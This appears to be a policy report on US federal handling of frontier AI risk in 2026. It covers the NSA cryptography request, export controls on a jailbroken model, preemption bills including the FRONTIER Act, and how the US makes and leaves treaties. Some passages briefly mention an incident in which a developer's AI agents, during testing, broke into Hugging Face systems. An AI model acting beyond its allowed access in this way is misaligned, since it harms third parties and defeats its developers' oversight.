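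The Justice Department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force is its task force on AI misuse, announced in November, Dille reported. In June, the president had already ordered the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecutors can seek real penalties, but the main federal hacking offences require intent, so they apply more readily to a criminal who directs an AI system to attack a hospital than to a developer that loses control of its own agents.

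### The request to pause cryptography research

From the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the companies had not broken the encryption that protects the internet but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

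On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that any further work was to go to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but could not establish whether every company had complied. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, writes that the NSA disputed these reports on 8 December.

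Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI responded with a joint statement on 5 December. They confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer encryption standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies did not announce a pause, and they defended the research as a way to find weaknesses early enough for defenders to act. They have restricted access to the findings, will not publish their methods, and plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027.

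Federal agencies had described the danger inconsistently. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA and two other bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice the same day called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both statements can be true, since a threat may be serious without being immediate, but a company or foreign government would have had trouble telling how worried officials were. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that by 5 December the administration and the companies were coordinating their public statements.

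VandeHei also reported that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to a secret regulatory regime, but named neither the models nor his sources. If the report is right, the government has in practice been deciding which models are too dangerous to release, although the June order disclaims any power to require approval.

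### What the president has said about the risk

The president's statements in autumn 2026 do not make the government's standard any clearer:

- **14 September:** He called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.
- **4 October:** He announced the Super Intelligence Force.
- **Early November:** He said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters.
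- **19 November:** He told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

These positions are compatible. A president may doubt that AI will destroy humanity, still worry about cyberattacks, and prefer to handle them through private requests rather than general rules. But he did not say in any of these statements how much risk would be too much. The statements are also a poor guide to what officials do, since the government took its strongest known action against a model three months before the president called the danger a hoax.

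### Flexible management or unpredictable discretion?

The controls differ in what they imply about acceptable risk.

| Control | Power to stop a release | Risk level implied |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duty, 2023–25 | None | None; the government only collected information |
| CAISI's testing agreements | None | Whatever the developer accepts |
| Testing order and framework, 2026 | None on paper | A secret level of cyber capability triggers review; no known limit on release |
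| Fable 5 export controls, June 2026 | Yes, for foreign users | Very strict if Anthropic described the jailbreak correctly; more moderate if Sacks did |
| Reported cryptography request, 2026 | None; companies could refuse | Strict; work should stop before a model can break encryption |

One argument for managing risk this way is that the technology changes faster than Congress can legislate. A rule written in 2025 might well have missed the danger posed by Mythos, which appeared in April. Officials acted three days after Fable 5's release, obtained a stronger safeguard and restored access in less than three weeks. The NSA also has expertise that few other agencies can match, and companies may share alarming discoveries more readily if they can do so privately. VandeHei called the cooperation over encryption "smart, proactive thinking".

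Others argue that nobody can predict how officials will use this discretion. Anthropic argued that if the government treated every narrow jailbreak as it had treated Fable 5's, developers could hardly release new frontier models. Yet officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, so some observers suspected the government was acting on a grudge. That motive is unproven, but Lutnick published no standard that could have ruled it out, and Kessler told Congress that no other department had needed to approve the letter. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters rather than rules that apply equally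 to everyone.

The Fable 5 case supports part of each view. It shows that Washington can restrict a frontier model within hours, which matters to any country that doubts whether the United States could act on a promise. But it gives that country little idea of when Washington would act again. Officials might hold every developer to a strict unpublished standard or be lenient with companies they like, and a foreign government could not tell which.

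Anthropic, the company subject to the control, says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute. Bullock likewise concludes that Congress should replace improvised controls with a law, whether or not this control was justified.

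## Federal bills that would trade preemption for a national standard

The 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws and put no federal safety rule in their place. In 2026 members of Congress began to propose taking some part of AI regulation away from the states and covering it with a federal rule. By 6 December none of these proposals had become law.

### The White House framework and Senator Blackburn's bill

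On 20 March 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework, which is a list of recommendations rather than a bill. It recommended that Congress bar states from regulating AI development but let them keep their general laws and protections for children, and that Congress not create a new federal body to write AI rules. Under these recommendations, states would give up a good deal of power over catastrophic risk without any federal body gaining a matching duty to limit it.

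Two days earlier Marsha Blackburn, the senator whose amendment removed the 2025 moratorium, had released a much longer proposal. Fox Rothschild's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026) describes a 291-page bill covering innovation, child protection, AI risk and liability, intellectual property and online content, including federal product-liability rules for AI systems. The bill's full name includes "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos". The bill fits Blackburn's 2025 position that Congress could override state laws once it had written its own protections.

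### What the Great American AI Act would require

On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the most detailed of these proposals, the Great American AI Act. It was a discussion draft, a text that sponsors publish for comment before introducing a bill. Obernolte had supported the moratorium and spent months looking for a Democratic partner, according to Bullock. Trahan, who had signed the House Democrats' 2025 letter against preemption, wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model were the reason for supporting a federal bill.

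Four parts of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) relate to catastrophic risk. The 269-page bill also covers jobs, education and research.

Section 102 would give CAISI a basis in statute. It would authorise $100 million a year for three years, compared with a current budget of $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). CAISI would leave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not regulate. It would license and supervise the auditors of frontier developers, but would still have no power to stop a release.

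Section 111 copies much of California's SB 53. Large developers would publish and follow a safety framework, and frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue would report serious incidents to CAISI within 15 days. The draft is stricter than the state laws on two points. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for the frameworks, so a developer could no longer comply with a short, vague one. Bullock cites xAI as a company whose cursory framework satisfies California's law. The draft would also make any loss of control over a frontier model reportable, even if nobody was hurt. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had a clear duty to report the Hugging Face break-in.

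A developer that broke these rules could owe up to $1 million for each day the violation lasted, and a court could order it to comply. The daily fine looks much heavier than California's maximum of $1 million per violation, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws do not clearly limit a developer to one violation a day.

Section 112 would require large developers to hire a licensed auditor every six months. The auditor would check compliance, as in Illinois, and also judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The draft defines the risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each.

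A model with a one in 100 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage has an expected damage of $10 billion. It would pass the test if it brought benefits worth $200 billion but fail if it brought benefits worth $5 billion, although it would be equally dangerous in both cases. The test is stricter than anything in the state laws, which let each developer choose its own threshold. But it does not set a ceiling on risk, because the danger it allows rises with the value of the model. The definition also does not specify whose benefits count, which would matter to a country that bore some of the danger and received few of the benefits.

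The draft also leaves unclear what would happen to a developer that failed the test. Bullock notes that it punishes a developer for not hiring an auditor or for withholding records, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's advice. An auditor would have to refer a violation to the federal attorney general if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Licensed auditors would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, so the threat of losing their licence would have to keep them careful.

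The fourth part concerns other countries. According to Bullock, Section 411 directs federal agencies to form "alliances or coalitions" with allied governments on AI research and technical standards. The GovInfo text of a separate Senate bill, S. 3952, has a section with the same heading. CAISI would also test models with allies and coordinate the US role in international forums on AI. This could give the United States and its allies the common methods for measuring danger that they would need before agreeing on a limit, though it would not itself commit anyone to one.

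### Which state laws the draft would displace

In exchange, section 121 would bar states from having or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means what a developer does before it makes a model available, including training, fine-tuning, testing, and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their common law, including on product liability, and their power over anything that happens once a model is in use. State attorneys general could enforce the new federal duties if they opted in.

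The federal duties apply only to frontier developers, but the preemption clause covers the development of any AI model. States would therefore also lose their power over the development of smaller models, and no federal safety rule would replace it.

According to Bullock, no existing preemption statute uses the words "specifically regulating", so courts would have to interpret them by comparison with other preemption language. A clause that preempts state laws "relating to" AI development would be broader, because courts read those words to cover any law that refers to the subject or has a connection with it. A clause covering only a state law that "expressly regulates" development would be narrower. Congress used that phrase in the CAN-SPAM Act, the federal statute on unwanted commercial email, and under it a state law is preempted only if the law's own text names and regulates the subject.

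The CAN-SPAM wording sets a facial test, in which a judge looks at the text of the state law, rather than a functional test, in which the judge looks at what the law makes people do. The outcome of *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012) depended on this difference. Federal law barred states from adding requirements for how slaughterhouses operate. California banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, and argued that a rule about sales was not a rule about slaughterhouses. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Otherwise, the Court reasoned, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by phrasing it as a ban on selling their meat.

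Bullock expects courts to treat the AI clause similarly. If a developer can obey a state's deployment rule only by training its models differently, the rule regulates development in practice. But the federal meat statute was worded more broadly than section 121, which also expressly exempts rules about deployment. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, says the clause covers laws "specifically targeting" development. That sounds closer to a facial test, though a summary would not bind a court.

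Three state laws show how much depends on the choice of test.

Either proposal would preempt most of California's SB 53. The law's central duties concern how a developer tests a model and decides whether to release it, and the draft classifies both as development. California might keep its rule on reporting incidents that involve models already in use, because the draft protects state laws on what happens after deployment. Trahan's office says the bill would "federalize" the three frontier laws, but Roll Call noted that the text does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

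Texas's AI act, known as TRAIGA, forbids building an AI system for the purpose of making sexual abuse images of children or unlawful deepfakes. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly preempt this ban because the state law explicitly regulates development. Texas could answer that its law covers AI systems, while the federal clause covers AI models, which are one component of a system. That argument would be weak if the offender had fine-tuned a model for that purpose, because the draft counts fine-tuning as development. Texas could still prosecute under its general laws on child abuse material.

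Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act is the hardest of the three to classify. It applies to companies that operate chatbots, so on its face it regulates deployment. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), DLA Piper expects laws on companion chatbots to survive. Bullock is less sure, because some of these laws may require behaviour that a company can achieve only through training. A duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine would survive under either test. A duty to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm might depend on whether a filter added after release works well enough, and a court would need technical evidence to decide that.

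### Narrow or broad preemption

Bullock would address these uncertainties through one-to-one preemption, in which Congress displaces state law only on the subjects the federal law itself regulates. A federal rule on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports would replace state rules on those three subjects and leave other state laws in place. Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thinks enacting it unchanged would do more harm than good.

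The main reason is that the draft would block future state laws. The frontier laws of 2025 and 2026 were first steps, and states would probably pass stricter ones as models became more dangerous. If Congress passed the draft soon, states could not do so from 2027 to 2029. Congress legislates on AI much less often than the states do, so the country might be left with rules designed for the models of 2026. Bullock also argues that child-safety groups have no reason to support a bill that endangers laws they care about and offers them nothing on child safety.

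The sponsors' case for a broader clause rests partly on small developers. California's AB 2013 requires developers of every size to publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office argues that transparency duties should fall on frontier developers and that the federal bill would spare start-ups and open-source developers. If that is right, the bill deliberately omits a rule for smaller models, and one-to-one preemption would defeat the purpose of that omission. In an article quoted by DLA Piper, Obernolte and Trahan wrote that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough". That is a good argument for national rules on frontier models, but it does little to support preemption where the bill provides no national protection.

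Another practical argument for breadth follows the same reasoning as *Harris*. A company that accepts federal duties in exchange for uniform rules wants to know that a state cannot bring back a displaced duty under another name. A very narrow clause would encourage states to do that. Congress could address this by listing the displaced subjects precisely and applying a functional test to those alone.

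The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against it within hours. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. White House support was also hard to win because the administration had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

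### What a three-year sunset changes

The draft's preemption clause would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. So would the transparency rules, the audits and the section establishing CAISI.

But the protections would start later than the preemption. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, states would lose their powers that day, while developers would have until 1 January 2028 to publish a framework and hire an auditor. Both the preemption and the protections would end on 1 January 2030, so a developer might go through only four six-monthly audits. For most of the first year, neither California nor the federal government could enforce a safety framework.

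Trahan's office says the expiry date would force Congress to stay engaged. It would also give Congress bargaining power over companies that wanted to keep a single national rule. Without a renewal, power would return to the states, so those companies would have to accept whatever duties Congress attached to the renewal.

The expiry of the federal duties has the opposite effect. An agency that may close in three years will struggle to recruit experts, and investors may hesitate to fund auditing firms for a market that could end just as soon. A foreign government relying on American inspectors would also know that they could disappear on a set date if Congress did nothing. The sponsors could have made the safety rules permanent and let only the preemption expire, which would have put the pressure on those who wanted preemption renewed.

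### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors revised the frontier part of the draft and introduced it as a separate bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, cited the incident in the announcement from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

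The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) classifies developers by AI spending as well as revenue. A "large" developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and a "very large" one at least $10 billion. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own framework. Only very large ones would need a licensed auditor to judge whether their models' benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules and have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks.

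The biggest addition is a power to stop a developer. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has several steps:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. In an emergency the order can come first.
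2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the secretary replaces it with a final order based on written findings.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only on fresh findings.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal court in Washington, D.C.

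Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. The secretary would have to send every order to Congress within three days and publish the final orders.

This would also become the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and any other order on that ground would be unenforceable. The rule looks like a response to the Fable 5 export controls, but it might not have prevented them, because Commerce relied partly on a regulation meant to keep technology from foreign military intelligence. A future secretary could again cite a danger other than imminent catastrophe.

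The emergency power would fill the largest gap in federal authority over frontier models. Unlike export controls, it would cover American users and a company's internal tests. Commerce could have used it to stop the kind of testing that led to the Hugging Face break-in, if it had found the risk serious enough. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk only as one that is "present or impending" and sets no minimum probability, so one secretary could stop a model over a one in 10,000 chance of disaster while the next tolerated a one in 100 chance. Courts would review whether a final order was arbitrary, but the bill would give them no probability threshold to apply.

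The preemption clause also changed, and now covers developers' disclosures, outside audits of developers, and incident reporting, all limited to catastrophic risk. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in these areas, but would expressly keep their laws protecting minors from AI. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause matches preemption to the functions the act takes over and aims it at the California, New York and Illinois laws. This comes close to the one-to-one bargain Bullock proposed.

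| State law | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Mostly preempted | Mostly preempted, if "new" covers existing duties |
| Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child abuse material | Probably preempted | Probably survives |
| Idaho's chatbot law | Uncertain | Survives where it protects minors |
| A ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, as in New York's original RAISE Act | Probably preempted | Uncertain |

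Two drafting problems remain. First, California could argue that SB 53, enacted in 2025, imposes no "new" obligations and so escapes the clause. The sponsors plainly intend the opposite, but a court would start with the text. Second, a state ban on releasing dangerous models is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports, so a state might still be able to ban a model as too risky after losing the power to require information about its risks. A developer would reply that the bill protects state deployment rules only if they put no obligation on developers over a model's release, which suggests that Congress wanted to keep states out of that decision.

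The new preemption clause also has no expiry date, so states would keep more of their present powers than under the June draft but lose the rest permanently. There would still be a gap between the start of preemption and the start of the federal duties meant to replace state ones. ARI, the group Carson leads, objected that preemption would take effect at once, while the market for licensed auditors would take years to develop. Congress could fix this with one sentence delaying preemption of each state duty until the matching federal duty was in force.

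### The Senate negotiations

Meanwhile, Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Commerce Committee chair) and Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat) were working on their own bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Reuters learned the terms from two Senate aides and two other people close to the talks.

The bill would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. In return, the bill would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify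 and test their models.

A duty of care would go further than the frontier laws, because a court could find that a developer had failed to take reasonable precautions even if it had followed its own framework. A power to block releases would differ from the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders if officials could use it before a danger became imminent. Much would depend on the wording, but the senators had published no text by 14 September. Cruz was now discussing a federal veto over new models, a year after he had wanted to stop state regulation with no federal replacement.

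Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying that child safety should come first. In September he said the committee might hold one later. The talks had not produced a law by 6 December.

### Money, the November election and the next Congress

AI companies and investors have funded political campaigns on both sides of the preemption dispute. Leading the Future, backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges and supports candidates who want a single national rule. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which favours AI safeguards and opposes preempting state laws without a strong federal replacement. Carson, who criticised the House bills, is one of that group's leaders. These sums are early commitments, not totals for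 the election, and are not evidence that the money changed any result.

Democrats won the November elections and are set to hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Any bills still pending when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

| Proposal | What it offers on catastrophic risk | Latest known position |
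|---|---|---|
| Blackburn's bill, 18 March | Provisions on AI risk and liability | Not enacted |
| White House framework, 20 March | No new regulator | Recommendations only |
| Great American AI Act, 4 June | Frameworks, incident reports, licensed auditors | Discussion draft; sponsors moved the frontier part to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), 23 July | The same, plus emergency orders | Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*; not enacted |
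| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | Duty of care and a power to block releases | No text published by 14 September; not enacted |

The new majority will decide which bills reach a vote, so Republicans will no longer be able to advance preemption on their own terms. Obernolte will be in the minority, and Trahan will have to win over Democrats whose AI commission rejected the June draft. The FRONTIER Act's narrower clause and its emergency power address part of their criticism.

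Democrats will not be able to legislate alone either. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump, who opposes robust regulation of AI, can block any bill that lacks two-thirds support in both chambers. Smith thinks the election could bring a federal standard but will not end the differences between state laws. The president wants preemption and many Democrats want binding safety rules. Until January 2029, neither side is likely to get what it wants without a compromise. If they cannot agree, the frontier laws will stay in force in three states, and the executive branch will keep restricting models case by case.

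## How the United States makes, carries out and leaves international commitments

The president negotiates for the United States, so a foreign government that wants a promise on AI risk will deal with the president or the president's officials. The form of the promise affects who else must agree to it, whether US courts will apply it, and how easily a later president can drop it.

Presidents make international commitments in four main forms, three of which bind the country under international law. A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. A congressional-executive agreement needs ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress, which may also authorize it in advance. A sole executive agreement needs no vote in Congress. The fourth, a political commitment, creates no legal duty. International lawyers use "treaty" for any binding written agreement between countries, but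 in US law the word covers only those that need the Senate's two-thirds consent.

| | Who must consent | Force in US courts | What Congress receives | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two thirds of the senators voting | Federal law, though courts often cannot apply it without an act of Congress | The full text, before the Senate votes | In practice, the president |
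| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and a majority in each house | Whatever force the act of Congress gives it | The text and legal basis, in a monthly report | Probably the president, though some dispute this; only Congress can repeal the act |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | Can displace state law in a few areas, but generally not an act of Congress | The text and legal basis, in a monthly report | The president |
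| Political commitment | The president or an agency | None | The text and legal basis, if it is significant or a senior committee member asks | The president or the agency, at any time |

### How often presidents use each form

US treaties have become rare. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) reports that President Clinton sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, George W. Bush about 12 and Obama about five. President Trump sent five in the first three and a half years of his first term. When House members asked in 2015 why the Iran nuclear deal had not gone to the Senate, Secretary of State John Kerry said that "you can't pass a treaty anymore."

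Binding agreements made outside the treaty process are more common than treaties but have also declined, from an average of 257 a year under Clinton to 148 under Obama. These figures include both agreements that Congress authorised and those that presidents made alone, known as sole executive agreements. Sole executive agreements are probably the minority, because the State Department cites a statute as its authority more often than any other source, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026).

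Nobody kept a central record of political commitments, so Bradley and colleagues built two databases, partly through freedom of information requests to more than twenty agencies. They collected over 3,000 commitments and concluded that most of the important agreements of the last three administrations were non-binding. Their count is far from complete, since the Defense Department alone identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements in response to the scholars' lawsuit, according to the Cato Institute's *Congress Can't Police Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About*.

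Political commitments suit presidents because they need no vote and, in the executive branch's view, can cover practically any subject. Most commentators think a sole executive agreement must rest on one of the president's own constitutional powers, such as recognising foreign governments or settling claims between countries. The State Department sometimes takes a broader view, and has cited only the president's "conduct of foreign relations" as authority for several economic agreements with Indo-Pacific countries.

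The two sides can also disagree about whether an agreement is binding. In the 1990s, the United States considered some defence memoranda with Australia, Canada and Britain to be binding, while its partners thought they were political commitments. Governments could avoid this in an AI agreement by stating in the text whether it is binding.

### What Congress finds out

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the State Department to tell Congress about binding agreements that do not go to the Senate. In 2022, Congress extended the law to some political commitments, effective September 2023. The department must now report each agreement or qualifying commitment after officials conclude it and again once it takes effect, citing the legal authority for it. It must also publish most of the texts within 120 days after they take effect.

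A political commitment qualifies if it could significantly affect US foreign policy, or if the chair or the senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing. But the Act exempts non-binding deals made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The NSA, an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, tests frontier models for hacking ability. If it made a non-binding deal with a foreign counterpart on when to hold a model back, Congress might never receive the text.

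The department has often missed its deadlines for reporting to Congress. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the department reported 90 of 311 agreements and commitments late between October 2023 and March 2025. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026) gives the example of an agreement that officials concluded in early November 2024 and Congress heard about almost five months later. Even when the department reports on time, Congress has no veto, because the Act requires the president only to inform Congress.

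### Carrying out a promise

Treaties are part of the supreme law of the land, but many are non-self-executing, which means courts cannot apply them until Congress passes a law to carry them out. The Supreme Court relied on this distinction in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). A treaty that limited AI developers would almost certainly need such a law, because only a statute can create a federal crime, and an agency needs money and legal powers from Congress to inspect companies.

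The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Senate approved it 83 to 0 in March 1988. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could issue its first limits that year because Congress had given it the power in 1977 to regulate threats to the ozone layer. In 1990 Congress added a detailed programme to the Clean Air Act.

That programme, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* (2015), applies directly to companies. It barred "any person" from producing more than a shrinking share of their earlier output. For the main chlorofluorocarbons, then common in refrigerators, the limit fell from 85 percent of 1986 output in 1991 to 15 percent in 1997, and production was due to end by 2000. Companies had to file quarterly reports. Congress also told the EPA to speed up the schedule if the Protocol's members did, and the agency later brought the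 end of most production forward to 1996 without a new act.

Congress limited state law too, but only slightly. For two years from 15 November 1990, states could not enforce rules on the design of new or recalled appliances if the purpose was to protect the ozone layer. Under the U.S. Code, if the statute and the Montreal Protocol conflict, the stricter one applies. The moratorium on state AI laws that the House passed in 2025 would have lasted ten years and set no federal limits in their place.

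The Montreal Protocol's members still meet every year and decide how much of the pesticide methyl bromide each country may use for critical needs. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA for breaching conditions in these decisions. The D.C. Circuit (2006), a federal appeals court, ruled that the decisions were not law that the EPA had to follow. A case note, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017), records the court's suggestion that treating them as law would raise serious constitutional questions. An international body could then have changed US law without a vote in Congress. The same problem could arise if a treaty let an international panel decide which AI models are too dangerous.

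Congress acted more slowly on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and opens chemical plants to international inspectors. The Senate approved the convention by 74 to 26 in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998. For about 18 months, the convention bound the United States, but no US law required private companies to declare their chemicals or admit inspectors. The act also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. If Congress attached similar exceptions to an AI agreement, other countries would find it much harder to check US test results.

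### Can a treaty give Congress new powers?

In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court held that Congress can pass the laws needed to carry out a valid treaty, even if it could not have passed them without the treaty. Lower courts had struck down an earlier federal law protecting migratory birds because they thought the subject belonged to the states. The United States then signed a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, to protect the birds, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden from enforcing the new law and lost.

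*Bond v. United States* (2014) tested how far this rule extends. Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist, spread irritant chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers almost any toxic chemical used to cause harm.

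All nine justices voted to overturn the conviction. Six concluded that the act did not cover the attack, because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant to turn local assaults, which states normally prosecute, into chemical weapons crimes. The other three thought that the act did cover the attack but that Congress had no power to punish Bond in this way. The majority's narrow reading left *Missouri v. Holland* standing, although at least two justices wanted to limit that precedent.

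An AI treaty would probably not depend on *Missouri v. Holland*, because Congress can already regulate frontier developers under its power over interstate commerce. *Bond* is more useful as a guide to drafting the law that carries out the treaty. A law aimed at large developers should raise little difficulty under *Bond*, but one that also covered a student modifying a small model at home would need to say so explicitly.

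### Who can take the country out

The Constitution sets out how the country joins a treaty but not how it leaves one. In 1798, Congress ended four treaties with France by statute. Congress and the president usually shared the decision to leave during the 19th century, but in the 20th century presidents increasingly acted alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026).

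In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court left open whether a president can end a treaty without Congress. President Carter had announced the end of a defence treaty with Taiwan without asking Congress, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members sued. The Court ordered the case dismissed without a majority opinion. Justice Rehnquist and three colleagues considered it a political question, meaning one that the elected branches must resolve. Justice Powell thought courts could decide such a case, but only once Congress had formally opposed the president. Justice Brennan would have ruled for Carter on the narrow ground that presidents decide which foreign governments to recognise, and Carter had just recognised the one in Beijing.

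Under the mainstream legal view, a president may unilaterally withdraw from a treaty if international law allows it and neither the Senate's resolution of consent nor a statute restricts withdrawal, according to Just Security. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, argues for a mirror-image rule, under which leaving an agreement would need the same kind of approval as joining it. Courts have not adopted this rule. *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (Zirpoli, 2025) notes that the president's power to leave trade agreements that Congress approved by statute is also contested.

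A 2023 law forbids the president to leave NATO without an act of Congress or the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. In 2020, however, the Justice Department had concluded that Congress cannot restrict a president's power to leave a treaty. That same year, President Trump withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty, which allows unarmed observation flights, without giving Congress the 120 days' notice that a statute required.

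No court has ruled on this conflict. Congress could put a clause like the NATO one in an AI treaty, and Powell's reasoning suggests that judges would be more willing to hear a case if it did. But a plaintiff would still need standing to sue, which requires a specific injury, and members of Congress have often failed to show one in past withdrawal cases.

Leaving a treaty does not repeal the law that carries it out. If a president withdrew the United States from the Montreal Protocol, producing chlorofluorocarbons in the country would still be illegal until Congress changed the Clean Air Act. A president hostile to the treaty might enforce the law weakly, but companies would have to consider that the next president could enforce it again.

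### The climate agreements

The United States has joined or left a climate agreement several times since 1992, and the Senate has approved only one of these steps.

| Date | Step | Domestic instrument |
|---|---|---|
| October 1992 | Joins the UN climate convention | Treaty with the Senate's consent |
| 12 November 1998 | Signs the Kyoto Protocol | Signature only; President Clinton never sends it to the Senate |
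| March 2001 | Rejects Kyoto | Announcement by President George W. Bush |
| 3 September 2016 | Joins the Paris Agreement | Acceptance by President Obama, without a vote |
| 4 November 2019 | Gives notice to leave Paris, effective a year later | Decision by President Trump |
| 20 January 2021 | Rejoins Paris, effective 19 February | Acceptance by President Biden |
| 27 January 2025 | Gives notice to leave Paris again, effective a year later | Executive order by President Trump |
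| 27 February 2026 | Gives notice to leave the climate convention, effective a year later | Presidential memorandum |

The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on emissions from rich countries. In July 1997, before negotiators had finished it, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the US economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol anyway, but the United States never became a party, so Bush did not need to withdraw from it. Other governments had spent years negotiating with an administration that could not get the Senate to approve the treaty.

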